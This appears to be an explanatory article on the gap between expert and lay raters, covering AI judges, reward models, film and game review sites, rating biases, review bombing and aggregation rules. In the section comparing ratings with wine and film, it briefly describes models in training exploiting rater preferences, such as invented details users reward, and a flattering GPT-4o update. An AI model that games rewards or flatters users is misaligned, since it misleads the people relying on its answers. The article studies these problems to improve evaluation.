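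### Which group AI judges agree with

Individual labels also matter when developers check an AI judge against human verdicts. Jha had three open-weight models, two Qwen models and one Google Gemma model, judge a sample of 2,500 MultiPref comparisons. All three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. A developer could therefore make any of these judges look slightly better by collecting the human verdicts from crowdworkers rather than experts.

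The difference is small compared with the judges' inconsistency. When Jha swapped the order of the two answers, the judges reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of comparisons. The least consistent judge leaned most towards the crowdworkers. Jha suggests that the judges may have learned crowdworkers' preferences during training, but couldn't test this without information about their training data.

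*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) gives examples in which AI judges agreed with experts rather than crowdworkers. In 48% of the conversations where the experts considered a reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought that it validated the other person's emotions or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. The 48% partly depends on how many crowdworkers read each conversation, since a larger group is more likely to include someone who misreads it.

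Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, tested an LLM judge on more technical material. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compared GPT-4o's answers with those of the older GPT-3.5 on 25 prompts in their own field. The dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%. Both groups agreed much more closely than the three psychiatrists who scored mental health answers in Jafari and colleagues' study, perhaps because choosing between a strong model and a weak one is easier than scoring answers from 1 to 5.

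GPT-4's judgments matched the dietitians' only 64% of the time and the psychologists' 60%. The experts objected to misleading or harmful advice that GPT-4 missed. GPT-4 also tended to rate more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts preferred answers a patient could follow. With 25 prompts per field, however, a gap of 11 or 12 points is only about three prompts.

### Trained writers and general readers

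The gap between experts and lay readers can be much larger in creative writing. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American master of fine arts (MFA) programmes. The writers wrote passages of up to 450 words imitating 50 award-winning authors, and AI models received the same instructions. The writers and 516 general readers with college degrees then chose between a human passage and an AI passage without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work. The researchers hired the general readers through Prolific, a site for recruiting paid study participants.

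The researchers ran the experiment first with ordinary AI models that had only instructions and sample passages to go on. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means training it further, on the complete works of each of 30 of the authors. The table shows how often each group of readers chose the AI passage:

| AI passage and question | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only: which is better written? | 27% | 57% |
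| Instructions only: which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned: which is better written? | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned: which is closer to the author's style? | 74% | 80% |

(The first two rows are calculated from odds ratios, which are easy to misread here. The researchers divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the odds of an AI win. Their odds ratio of 0.13 for the trained writers therefore means that AI won 27% of the time, not 12%. They describe the trained writers' preference for human passages as six- to eightfold, but human passages won less than three times as often as AI ones.)

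When the models were given only instructions, the two groups were 30 points apart on writing quality and preferred opposite sides. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages and the gap was 12 points. The readers and the question were the same, so the size of the gap depended heavily on the texts, much as the gap between critics and audiences depends on the mix of films. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also long out of date. A developer can't assume that experts and users will differ as much over a new model's writing as they did over an old one's.

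It isn't clear what the trained writers were reacting to. They were much less likely to choose a passage if detection software identified it as AI-generated, while this made little difference to general readers. The software flagged 97% of the passages from AI models that were only given instructions, but 3% of those from fine-tuned models. The writers may have disliked faults common in AI text, such as clichés, or they may have recognised AI text and disapproved of it. Clichés explained only about 16% of the link between detection and preference. The human passages also came from the writers' own peers, which may have made this group, but not the general readers, more likely to prefer them.

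The trained writers agreed with each other far more than the general readers did. For passages written from instructions, Fleiss' kappa on writing quality (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect) was 0.41 among the writers and 0.08 among the readers. After fine-tuning, the writers' kappa on quality rose to 0.67, even though the software could hardly detect the AI passages any more. So the writers probably agreed not only because they could all spot AI text.

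The general readers agreed little with one another, but their average judgment was still informative. Three trained writers and 19 general readers judged each pair of passages written from instructions. If kappa is treated as a correlation, which is only roughly right, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.68 for the writers' average and 0.62 for the readers'. So each group had a fairly stable collective view, and the two views differed. A dataset with one general reader per pair would have been mostly noise.

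In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) studied the preferences of 101 readers across five collections of stories. They estimated which features of a text best predicted each reader's preferences, then sorted the readers into two clusters without using their backgrounds. Most lay readers fell into one cluster and most critics and professional writers into the other, with literature students spread across both. Sentence structure and readability mattered more in the mostly lay cluster, while themes, rhythm and shifts in emotion mattered more in the mostly expert one.

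This fits the idea that expertise is a matter of degree, but each collection had its own stories and readers, so the clusters could partly reflect differences between the stories. Lay readers preferred AI text 57.6% of the time in one collection, while experts preferred it only 13.1% and 2.2% of the time in two others. These percentages can't be used to measure the gap between the groups, because the lay readers compared text from a small AI model with text by average human writers, whereas the experts compared AI text with work by the novelist Patricio Pron or with stories from *The New Yorker*.

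### Reward models trained on one group's taste

If experts and lay readers have different tastes in writing, a reward model trained on one group's judgments should do worse at predicting the other's. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained reward models on 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited. They assumed that each edited version was better than its draft, so they didn't have to ask experts to choose between two bad paragraphs.

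In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) trained theirs on the votes of Reddit users, who are much closer to an ordinary audience. They collected 43,827 pairs of human-written stories from a forum where people respond to writing prompts, and took the story with more votes as the better one. To reduce other influences on the votes, they used only pairs in which the winning story was posted later and so had less time to collect votes, and they balanced the pairs so that longer stories didn't win more often. Their best model predicted 78% of the votes on stories it hadn't seen.

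Both teams tested their models on the same five sets of comparisons. The table gives the share of human verdicts that each team's best model predicted:

| What people compared | Who judged | Trained on expert edits | Trained on Reddit votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI drafts and edited versions | Experts | 72.6% | 47.8% |
| Human text and AI text | Experts | 99.8% | 50.2% |
| Longer stories, human or AI | Experts | 80.6% | 47.2% |
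| Two human passages | Experts | 67.3% | 66.8% |
| Two AI answers | Arena visitors | 51.0% | 53.8% |

The model trained on Reddit votes did no better than chance at predicting experts' verdicts whenever AI text was involved. But on passages by award-winning authors and trained writers' imitations of them, it did as well as the model trained on expert edits. This suggests that Reddit users and experts may like similar things in human writing. The Reddit model's training data contained no AI text, which may partly explain why it failed when AI text was involved.

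The model trained on expert edits may have scored 99.8% partly by recognising AI text, since AI-detection software scored 100% on the same comparisons by choosing whichever text looked more human. But the model learned more than that, because it beat the detector on the edited drafts and on the two human passages. In a separate check, nine professional writers ranked new AI passages, and their preferences matched the model's 66% of the time.

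Neither model could predict the choices of Arena's visitors. Part of the reason is probably noise in those choices, since even the best of the other AI systems tested predicted only 59.6% of them correctly. "Users" may also be too broad a category. Reddit readers voting on stories and Arena visitors comparing chatbots are both ordinary users of what they rate, but a model trained on the Reddit votes was little help in predicting the Arena choices.

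Most reward models learn from a mixture of judgments about many kinds of answer, and they may pick up little about style. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of AI-written texts in English and Chinese, ranging from poems to product manuals. The set excludes texts with serious grammatical or factual errors and pairs that differ greatly in length. Eleven trained experts scored the texts for creativity, style and emotional effect. On average, four standard reward models chose the text the experts preferred 52.7% of the time, barely above chance, even though reward models reach about 95% on a well-known benchmark made up mostly of more objective judgments.

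Ying and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly teach models to detect errors. That is plausible, but one of the four models was built for mathematics, so its failure on poetry isn't very informative. Two of the four also have identical English scores in every genre, which looks like a copying mistake.

They contrast the 52.7% with 81.8% for reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing, but 81.8% is the best single model's score in English. The three such models average about 65% across both languages. The benchmark also has no lay judges, so it can't show whether the standard models failed because they had learned users' tastes instead of experts', or because they had learned neither group's.

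### Where the comparison with film and wine breaks down

Users may like an AI answer because they haven't noticed a mistake in it, a problem that film ratings mostly don't have. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined samples of disagreements between raters and found that errors in the answers played a part in 14% of those from MultiPref and 24% of those from HelpSteer2. Errors that all the raters missed wouldn't cause disagreement, so the number of missed errors could be much larger.

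Critics and audiences who disagree about a film may both be reporting their tastes accurately, but when a dietitian and a user disagree about a meal plan, the dietitian may have seen a mistake that the user would also object to if someone pointed it out. Szymanski and colleagues assume, probably correctly, that ordinary users often miss such mistakes, but they didn't measure this. Developers could test it by showing users the expert's objection and asking them to choose again. If users changed their minds, the original disagreement was not a difference in taste.

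The groups in AI datasets also don't correspond closely to critics and audiences. Zhang and colleagues report that MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers both came from Prolific, so the dataset compares paid raters who have graduate degrees with paid raters who mostly don't. Unlike real users, neither group needed the answers.

Paid raters may be more careful than real users, less interested, or both. The general readers in the creative writing experiment needed a degree and a perfect record of accepted work on Prolific, and they had to justify each choice in two or three sentences. Few people read a chatbot's answer that way. The gap between experts and real users could be larger or smaller than the gap between experts and crowdworkers, and none of the studies here measures it directly.

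The biggest difference is that AI developers use the ratings to change the thing being rated. A bottled wine stays the same whatever score it gets. A winemaker can try to please a critic with the next vintage, but that takes a year, and the winemaker can't control the weather. An AI model in training produces huge numbers of answers and becomes more likely to give the kinds that score well, so it can learn to exploit preferences that hardly showed up in the original ratings.

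Suppose a model can give 100 different answers to a question. Experts and users rate 95 of them alike, but the other five contain a confident, invented detail that users rate highly and experts reject. Training on the users' ratings would push the model towards those five answers, even though the two groups' ratings would correlate well over all 100 and a developer might reasonably decide that it didn't matter which group to hire. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that was excessively flattering. Its training had included users' thumbs-up clicks.

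A reward model that predicts its own raters well can still be poor at selecting answers for a different group. Fein and colleagues had AI models generate 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their Reddit-trained reward model to pick each prompt's best and worst story. Crowdworkers preferred the story picked as best only 56.4% of the time, although the reward model had predicted 78% of Reddit votes. Developers who measure the gap between experts and users before training should therefore measure it again on the trained model's answers.

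## Finding out why the groups disagree before combining them

A developer can measure the gap between experts and users without knowing its cause, but the right remedy depends on the cause. *Biases in online reputation systems* (Sterner, 2026) surveys research on ratings in online markets and sorts biases by whether they shift the average, add scatter, or make later ratings depend on earlier ones. A remedy for one kind of bias often makes another worse.

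Sterner treats each rating as a true value plus an error, which leaves no room for lasting differences in taste. Bondi and Rossi (2026), in *Online Reviews*, count taste as a separate component, alongside quality, expectations, context, strategic distortion and the decision to post a review at all. Developers can rule out the other explanations in this order:

| Possible cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
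| Random error | Raters contradict their own earlier verdicts | Collect more ratings per item |
| Strictness | One group scores nearly everything lower but ranks items the same way | Adjust each rater's scores, or ask for comparisons |
| Selection | The gap changes when both groups rate items they didn't choose | Assign items at random |
| Different questions | The gap shrinks when the instructions become clearer | Rewrite the question and ask again |
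| Prejudice | Verdicts change when only an irrelevant feature changes | Hide the feature |
| A campaign | Sudden bursts, new accounts, copied text | Require proof of use, and set suspect ratings aside |

Strictness comes before prejudice because a group that marks everything down will also mark down whatever a prejudiced group would.

### Strict raters and the films they choose

People who have seen a lot of films tend to choose better ones and to be harder to please. *The Good, the Bad and the Picky* (Bondi, Rossi and Stevens, 2025) found that these tendencies together penalise good films. The study used data on more than 9,000 films from IMDb, which publishes separate scores from its 1,000 most active users, and 15 million individual ratings from the recommendation site MovieLens.

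In a shorter article for managers, *Research* (2025), Bondi and colleagues report that films with at least one award or nomination received over 5% more ratings from the top 1,000 users than similar films without one. These users also scored 98% of films lower than the average user. Yet the two groups' scores correlated very highly, so most of the gap reflected strictness, not taste. *The Good, The Bad and The Picky* (2023), an earlier version of the study, attributes the strictness to users' choice of films. People who choose well get used to good films and then rate a film of any given quality lower.

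The invented ratings below, out of 10, show how this can put films in the wrong order:

| Rater | *Harbour* | *Orchard* | *Turbo* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dara | 6 | 5 | not seen |
| Eli | not seen | 7 | 6 |
| Finn | not seen | 9 | 8 |
| Average | 6 | 7 | 7 |

Dara prefers *Harbour* to *Orchard*, and Eli and Finn both prefer *Orchard* to *Turbo*. But *Harbour* has the lowest average because only Dara, a strict rater, saw it.

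Bondi and colleagues correct for this by comparing each person's ratings with the average ratings of the same films. Dara rated *Harbour* at its average and *Orchard* 2 points below its average. She is 1 point low on average, so the correction adds 1 to both her ratings. Eli is half a point low on average and Finn is 1.5 points high. After these adjustments, the films average 7, 7 and 6.5.

The first round underestimates Dara's strictness, because the average for *Harbour* was just her own rating. The new averages are better, so the procedure compares everyone's original ratings with them and works out new adjustments. It repeats this until the numbers settle:

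| Round | Dara | Eli | Finn | *Harbour* | *Orchard* | *Turbo* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | +1 | +0.5 | -1.5 | 7 | 7 | 6.5 |
| 2 | +1.5 | +0.25 | -1.75 | 7.5 | 7 | 6.25 |
| 3 | +1.75 | +0.13 | -1.88 | 7.75 | 7 | 6.13 |
| Final | +2 | 0 | -2 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

When Bondi and colleagues applied their correction to real ratings, it reversed more than 8% of the comparisons between two films. The corrected ratings also matched awards and nominations more closely. This closer match is weaker evidence for the correction than it seems, because strict users watch more award-winning films, so raising their ratings tends to raise those films' scores whether or not the films are better.

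The top 1,000 users can't lower a popular film's average rating much by themselves. The IMDb films had about 72,000 ratings each on average. If 1,000 of a film's 72,000 raters scored it one point lower than everyone else, its average would fall by only about 0.014 points. Strict raters lower the average much more when an item has few ratings, as most AI answers do.

The correction also needs raters to have some films in common. *Orchard* links Dara to the others. If she had seen only *Harbour*, nobody could tell whether she was strict or the film was mediocre. The procedure also can't distinguish generosity from enthusiasm. If Finn rated only thrillers and loved them more than most people do, it would treat his enthusiasm as generosity and lower the thrillers' scores.

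How strict people are can strongly affect their ratings even when they don't choose what they rate. Shahout, Peisakhovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Interface Design to Mitigate Inflation in Recommender Systems*, studied Piki, a music app that plays 30-second clips and requires users to choose "dislike", "like" or "super-like" before moving on. A rating depended more on how generous the user was with other songs than on how other users had rated the song (standardised regression coefficients of 0.28 and 0.11). Some of that difference may reflect taste, since one listener's "like" only partly predicts what another will enjoy.

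Piki had earlier changed its buttons so that "dislike" unlocked after 3 seconds, "like" after 6 and "super-like" after 12. Users became pickier, and those who had liked every song stopped doing so. The coefficient for other people's ratings of the song rose from about 0.06 to 0.11. The ratings seem to have become more informative, but the delays may also have led impatient users to dislike songs they had nothing against. Changes in ratings caused by the buttons can therefore be mistaken for changes in opinion. In a randomised trial, a longer wait for "like" reduced likes and increased super-likes, presumably because people who had already waited 9 seconds didn't mind waiting another 3.

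### What comparisons remove and what they leave

Comparisons remove the effect of this kind of strictness without any correction, as they did with Ana and Ben's wines. Dara puts *Harbour* above *Orchard*, and Eli and Finn put *Orchard* above *Turbo*, so together the comparisons give the right order.

They don't remove the effects of who chose to see what. If only people who love slow dramas watch *Harbour*, the finding that it beats *Orchard* reflects only their taste. Bondi's *Alone, Together. Product Discovery Through Consumer Ratings* uses a mathematical model to show that such selection can favour lower-quality and more polarising products. People who buy something despite its flaws must have a particular liking for it, so they rate it highly. Selection by taste can therefore inflate a film's score while selection by experience lowers it, and a developer can't assume that the two effects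 will cancel out.

IMDb can't assign films to its users, but AI developers can randomly assign prompts and answers, at least to paid raters. They could also let some raters choose their own prompts and see whether the gap between experts and users changes. If it does, at least part of the original gap came from selection.

People who make more comparisons also have more influence. Someone who makes 500 has 100 times the influence of someone who makes five, unless the developer limits or reweights their contributions. Raters also differ in how readily they call a tie, much as they differ in strictness. If experts call more ties than users do, the groups' verdicts will often differ even if they never prefer opposite answers. Counting ties separately from opposite preferences, as Jha did with MultiPref, keeps developers from mistaking this for a difference in taste.

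### Raters answering different questions

If two groups still disagree about the same randomly assigned comparisons, they may have understood the task differently, as when wine critics judged how a bottle would mature and Vivino users judged how it tasted that night. Zhang and colleagues looked for this and other sources of disagreement in samples from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They included only disagreements in which at least one rater had a clear preference, and often found more than one source, so the percentages add up to more than 100:

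| Type | Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal | What the AI is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusal | Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
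| Refusal | Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Error | Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One prompt asked the AI to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one answer, the AI introduced itself as a robust, scalable server, while in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited for input. A rater could reasonably prefer either, depending on what they thought the person wanted. A developer can add that information to the prompt or leave the prompt out of the dataset.

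Differences in style are harder to interpret. For example, two AI answers to the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. If the instructions told raters to judge for someone in a hurry, most would probably choose the shorter answer. Any remaining disagreement would be more likely to reflect a difference in taste. But that instruction would also stop raters from reporting their own preferences, so it only makes sense if the developer knows that users are in a hurry.

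Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences cause most disagreements, but they inferred the causes from the texts without asking the raters. They also classified only pairs on which raters disagreed. AI answers often differ in length, so many of the pairs on which raters agreed probably do too. If 38% of those pairs also differed noticeably in length, length would explain little of the disagreement. The researchers agreed only moderately with each other about the causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6 in each dataset.

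They also didn't separate experts from crowdworkers, so their percentages can't explain the gap between the two groups. A developer could apply the same categories to the MultiPref comparisons where all the experts chose one response and all the crowdworkers chose the other, and to a sample where the two groups agreed. If the experts mostly objected to errors, the developer would need a different remedy than if the groups disagreed about bullet points.

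Developers should investigate why the groups disagree before training, because a standard reward model won't show which pairs were contested. Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models on the majority verdicts and others on all the individual verdicts. Both kinds predicted similar reward gaps for pairs that divided raters and pairs that didn't. An AI judge named a winner about as often in the divisive MultiPref pairs (73.8%) as in those with high agreement (73.1%).

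They then trained models to predict both the average opinion and how much raters' opinions would vary. Given one pair that strongly divided raters and one that didn't, the best of these models identified the divisive pair about 62% of the time on MultiPref and 65% on HelpSteer2. Ordinary reward models did slightly worse than chance. These predictions could help a developer decide which prompts to examine by hand, though they won't show why people disagree.

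### Prejudice

Raters can also agree on the question but mark an item down for something unrelated to its quality. *Bad Apples on Rotten Tomatoes* (Aguiar, 2026) compared critics' and the public's ratings of 12,657 films to test whether the public does this to films with women in leading roles. Critics rated female-led and male-led films about equally, while the public rated female-led films lower on both IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes.

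Aguiar's online appendix gives the figures on a scale from 10 to 100. After adjustment for genre, studio, year and other differences, critics scored female-led films 1.0 point higher than male-led ones, and IMDb users scored them 2.6 points lower, so the two groups differed by about 3.5 points in how they rated female-led films relative to male-led ones. IMDb users also scored male-led films about 4 points higher than critics did, but a group's general strictness or generosity cancels out because each group's scores for female-led films are compared with its own scores for male-led films.

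In 2019 Rotten Tomatoes began marking reviews as verified if the reviewer could prove they had seen the film. Compared with critics, unverified reviewers rated female-led films 4.3 points lower relative to male-led ones. Among verified reviewers the difference was 0.4 points and not statistically significant. Aguiar concludes that a particular group of reviewers is responsible for the gap, and that the public has no general bias against female-led films.

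The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. The 95% confidence interval for verified reviewers runs from about 4.0 points lower to 3.1 points higher, so their true gap could be nearly as large as the unverified reviewers'. The result also depends on what counts as a female film. Aguiar tried two other definitions, films with a woman among the top three cast members and films that pass the Bechdel test (two women talk to each other about something other than a man). Under either definition, even the unverified reviewers' gap was not statistically significant.

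Female-led films received more of the lowest scores, mainly from men, who supply 79% of a typical film's IMDb ratings, but these scores explain only part of the gap. Relative to critics, IMDb users gave female-led films the lowest score an extra 1.1% of the time. If those users would otherwise have given 65, this lowered the average by about 0.6 points, roughly a sixth of the 3.5-point gap. By the same calculation, the lowest scores explain about a third of the gap for unverified reviewers on Rotten Tomatoes. The rest must come from less extreme ratings, which suggests that more people contribute to the gap than a few who always give the minimum.

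Verification also changes who rates a film. People who dislike the idea of a female-led film are less likely to buy a ticket, so verified reviewers may be fairer partly because fewer of them have this bias. An experiment by Waguespack and Stroube, reported by Maryland Today, suggests that reluctance to see female-led films is fairly common. They used ChatGPT to write 20 film plots, randomly assigned male or female leads, and asked 800 people how much they wanted to see each film. People were less interested in the films with female leads.

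The experiment also has the advantage of not needing critics as a neutral standard. *Leading Ladies, Lagging Ratings* (2025) analyses films from 1998 to 2008 and finds that, as women took more of the leading roles, audience ratings fell but the chance of winning awards rose. Audiences may have been prejudiced against these films, award juries may have favoured them, or both. An experiment that changes only the lead can distinguish these explanations, which the gap between experts and the public can't do.

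Developers can test raters the same way by showing them answers that differ only in an irrelevant feature. For example, a developer could label a passage as human for half of the trained writers and as AI for the other half. Comparing the two halves' ratings would help show whether the writers objected to the prose or to its source. If the label changed the ratings, the developer should hide it in future.

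### Campaigns

People sometimes rate an item in order to change its score. Gamers call it "review bombing" when many people post very low ratings within a short time. *The Last of Us Part II*, a horror game released in June 2020, is among the best-known cases. Some players objected to its two female protagonists and its lesbian and gay characters. Trailers and other advance publicity had given them time to organise.

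Cantone, Tomaselli and Mazzeo (2021), in *Ideology-driven polarisation in online ratings*, analysed 51,120 English reviews of the game on Metacritic. About 70% gave a score of 0, 1 or 10. A wave of very negative reviews arrived in the first four to six days, followed by a longer wave of very positive ones. Some later reviewers wrote that they were giving the game a 10 it didn't deserve to offset the negative reviews. The average user score settled at 5.7, though almost no reviewers held an opinion close to that.

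Most of these reviewers were probably real people. Cantone and colleagues looked for signs of fake accounts, such as usernames made up only of numbers, near-identical names and repeated text, and found them in fewer than 4% of reviews. This may be an underestimate, since Metacritic could have already removed some fakes and convincing ones are hard to spot. But 79% of the accounts had reviewed nothing else, with similar proportions on both sides. Deleting those accounts would have removed most of the attackers and defenders, along with anyone else who joined because they had just played the game.

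*A NLP Approach to "Review Bombing" in Metacritic PC Videogames User Ratings* used a simpler test, flagging 68 PC games whose critic and player scores differed by 4 points or more. Its author, Javier Coronado-Blázquez, calls the threshold ad hoc. The flagged games had an average of 777 reviews each, compared with 80 for the others, which could reflect a campaign or the fact that big releases attract more reviews. Some reviewers were open about their aims, including one who was "just here to help that score get lower".

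A definition based on distance from critics assumes that the critics are right. If players find a serious fault that critics missed, their low ratings will look like manipulation, and a worse fault will make them look more suspicious. Complaints about the flagged games often concerned prices, disappointing remakes and broken promises, which a customer might reasonably mind. Coronado-Blázquez also mentions *Overwatch 2*, for which two thirds of the reviews were in Chinese and 97% of those were negative. Players in China had lost access to the game after a business agreement ended, so they shared a grievance and may not have needed anyone to organise them.

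The same definition misses campaigns that don't produce a large gap. Supporters can pull the average back up, as they did for *The Last of Us Part II*, and a campaign can inflate a bad game's score. Coronado-Blázquez defined review bombing as a score of 1 or less for one of the flagged games, and trained a classifier that identified it with 88% accuracy. The classifier learned to recognise reviews that met this definition, so its accuracy is not evidence that the definition was any good.

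Better signs include a burst of ratings before anyone could have finished the game, accounts created together, copied text, and reviews that state an aim of moving the score, none of which depend on what critics thought. No single sign is conclusive, and a popular release can produce a burst of new accounts on its own, so platforms should look for several signs at once. Proof of purchase is stronger evidence, but Sterner warns that strict verification can leave fewer and less representative raters.

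Cantone and colleagues suggest letting people rate a game before release and again afterwards. The first score would record their expectations, and a rush of new accounts before release would be easier to recognise as suspicious. They also propose that experienced users act as jurors, judging reviews that the platform assigns to them. Because jurors couldn't choose the game, they would have less chance to organise for or against a particular one.

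Reviewers who take part in an organised campaign may still be sincere. Someone who gives a game 0 to protest against its publisher is answering a different question from someone who rates its gameplay. A platform could give protests a separate place, which would keep them visible and make the score more useful to people deciding whether to play.

### Who gives feedback on AI answers

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chatbots are prone to most of these problems. Clicking is usually optional, so the result depends on who chooses to click. Suppose 1,000 people receive an answer and 700 are satisfied. If 1% of the satisfied people click thumbs-up and 4% of the others click thumbs-down, there will be 7 positive clicks and 12 negative ones. The approval rate would be 37% even though 70% of people were satisfied, and it would still be 37% with a million people.

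This error can also distort comparisons between two versions of a chatbot. If a chattier version satisfies the same 700 people but gets 2% of them to click instead of 1%, its approval rate rises to 54%. The developer would see a large improvement even though no more users were satisfied. Developers could detect much of this problem by asking a random sample of users for a verdict and reporting how many reply. Making everyone reply, as Piki does, would get more answers but also more careless ones.

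The form of the question also affects who replies. Murphy (2025), in *Clicks or Comments?*, mathematically analyses the trade-off between detail and response rate, assuming that detailed reviews are more informative but that people submit them less often. A developer who replaces a thumbs-up/thumbs-down rating with a five-question form may learn more from each person but hear mainly from people with spare time or a strong complaint.

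People also choose what to ask. Experienced users probably set harder tasks and expect more, so a chatbot that attracts them could get worse feedback than a weaker one that people use for easy questions, just as *Harbour* had the lowest average. Comparing two answers to the same prompt removes this unfairness, but topics that active users like will still dominate the data unless the developer samples prompts differently.

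A campaign can need surprisingly few people. If 10,000 users a month ask about a political dispute and 1% click a feedback button, 100 organised people who each ask about it and click once will supply half the feedback on that topic. They would be hard to notice among millions of users. Unlike on Metacritic, though, there would be no public score, so they would have less incentive to take part and nobody would organise a response.

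Developers can look for similar prompts from new accounts within a short period, and test whether the ratings depend on the answer. If a group of accounts gives a thumbs-down to every answer about the dispute, including opposite ones, developers can't use those clicks to tell which answer is better. On public comparison sites such as Arena, hiding the models' names makes it harder to favour one, but someone who recognises a model's style could still vote for it every time.

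Paid raters have fewer opportunities to do this because the developer chooses the raters and what they judge. They can still share tips or copy verdicts from an AI model, and experts can have their own interests. A panel of lawyers might prefer answers that tell people to consult a lawyer, even without discussing it, because they have seen what happens to people who don't or because the advice is good for business. The developer could check by having the panel judge cases where a lawyer clearly isn't needed, such as returning a faulty kettle.

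## Choosing the rule that turns many ratings into one score

Developers who have ruled out noise, strictness and misunderstood questions still have to combine the remaining judgments into one score or ranking. The procedure they use is an aggregation rule, and different rules can produce different rankings from the same ratings.

Suppose ten people rate three films from 0 to 10. All ten give film P a 6. Seven give Q a 9 and three give it a 4. Six give R a 7 and four give it a 2. A rating of 6 or more counts as positive. The last column shows R's score if one person changes a 7 to a 0.

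| Rule | P | Q | R | Order | R after one switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 7.5 | 5 | Q, P, R | 4.3 |
| Trimmed mean, without the highest and lowest rating | 6 | 7.75 | 5.13 | Q, P, R | 4.5 |
| Median | 6 | 9 | 7 | Q, R, P | 4.5 |
| Majority judgment | 6 | 9 | 7 | Q, R, P | 2 |
| Share of positive ratings | 100% | 70% | 60% | P, Q, R | 50% |

The mean uses the size of every rating but can hide disagreement, as it did with Ana and Cleo's wines. A single rater out of ten can move the mean by at most 1 point, and a single rater out of a thousand can move it by at most 0.01.

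A trimmed mean leaves out a fixed number of ratings at each end, which limits the effect of a few extreme raters. R scores higher than P only when the trimmed mean leaves out four ratings at each end, because it then averages the middle two and is the same as the median.

The median depends only on the middle of the list. The three people who gave Q a 4 could have given it a 0 without changing its median. A single hostile rater therefore usually has little effect. If one rater switched to 0, P's median would still be 6 and Q's would still be 9. But R's raters are split six to four, and one switch to 0 can lower its median by 2.5 points while lowering its mean by only 0.7. The median is least stable when raters split into two groups of similar size, as experts and users might.

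Majority judgment, a voting method developed by the mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, also uses the middle rating. Raters choose grades such as "excellent" or "poor", so nobody has to assume that the step from 4 to 5 means as much as the step from 8 to 9. With an even number of raters, the lower of the two middle grades counts, which is why R falls to 2. If two items tie, the organiser removes one middle grade from each and compares the new middle grades, and repeats this until they differ.

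The share of positive ratings depends only on which side of the line each rating is on, so P comes first although nobody liked it very much. If the line were at 7 instead of 6, P's share would drop from 100% to 0%. This rule suits someone who wants to know how likely a viewer is to find a film acceptable. The mean is better for estimating how much viewers enjoyed the film on average, if they use the numbers in roughly the same way.

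### Rotten Tomatoes, Metacritic and IMDb

Rotten Tomatoes calls a film "Fresh" if its Tomatometer score, the share of positive reviews, is at least 60%, so R would qualify but would lose the label if one positive review became negative. According to the site's help pages, one review with 3 stars out of 5 can count as positive ("Fresh") and another as negative ("Rotten"). Critics who submit their own reviews choose the label, and the site's staff label the others by whether the text leans positive or negative.

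For audiences, the line is fixed at 3.5 stars out of 5. A 3-star rating can therefore count as positive from a critic but not from a viewer, which could explain some of the gap between the Tomatometer and the Popcornmeter. Rotten Tomatoes also publishes an average of the critics' numerical ratings, which better distinguishes a film that every critic liked slightly from one that most critics loved.

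The Metascore is a weighted mean, so it keeps more of the detail in each review. However, Metacritic must first convert every review to a scale from 0 to 100. Its staff choose a number for film reviews that don't give one, but not for game reviews. For films and albums, Metacritic also spreads the averages over a wider range, generally raising high scores and lowering low ones, so a film's Metascore can differ from the weighted mean of its reviews.

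Converting a critic's letter grade to a number can change what the critic meant. Greenwood-Ericksen, Poorman and Papp (2013), in *On the Validity of Metacritic in Assessing Game Value*, point out that Metacritic turns a B into 75 and a B- into 67. Many American readers would expect a B to mean about 85, as it usually does at school. Metacritic spaces the letters evenly, whereas schools give an F to everything in roughly the bottom half of the scale. The two conversions would produce quite different averages from the same reviews, and neither is obviously wrong.

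Metacritic refuses to disclose how it weights each critic (*Can you tell me how each of the different critics are weighted*, 2023), so nobody outside the company can check the weights. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Unravelling the magic and alchemy of Metacritic* mentions a possible justification, that fans might otherwise pester the most influential publications for good reviews. But without the weights, outsiders can't tell how far one critic can move a score. In an equally weighted average of 20 reviews, a critic who gives 40 instead of 90 lowers the result by 2.5 points. If that critic counted three times as much as each of the others, the drop would be 6.8 points.

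IMDb uses a weighted mean for its users' votes and keeps the formula secret to make manipulation harder. According to the site's explanation, quoted in a reply on its forum, not all votes have the same impact, and IMDb may change the calculation when it detects unusual voting. Each title's ratings page also shows the unweighted mean, so readers can still see how much difference the weighting makes.

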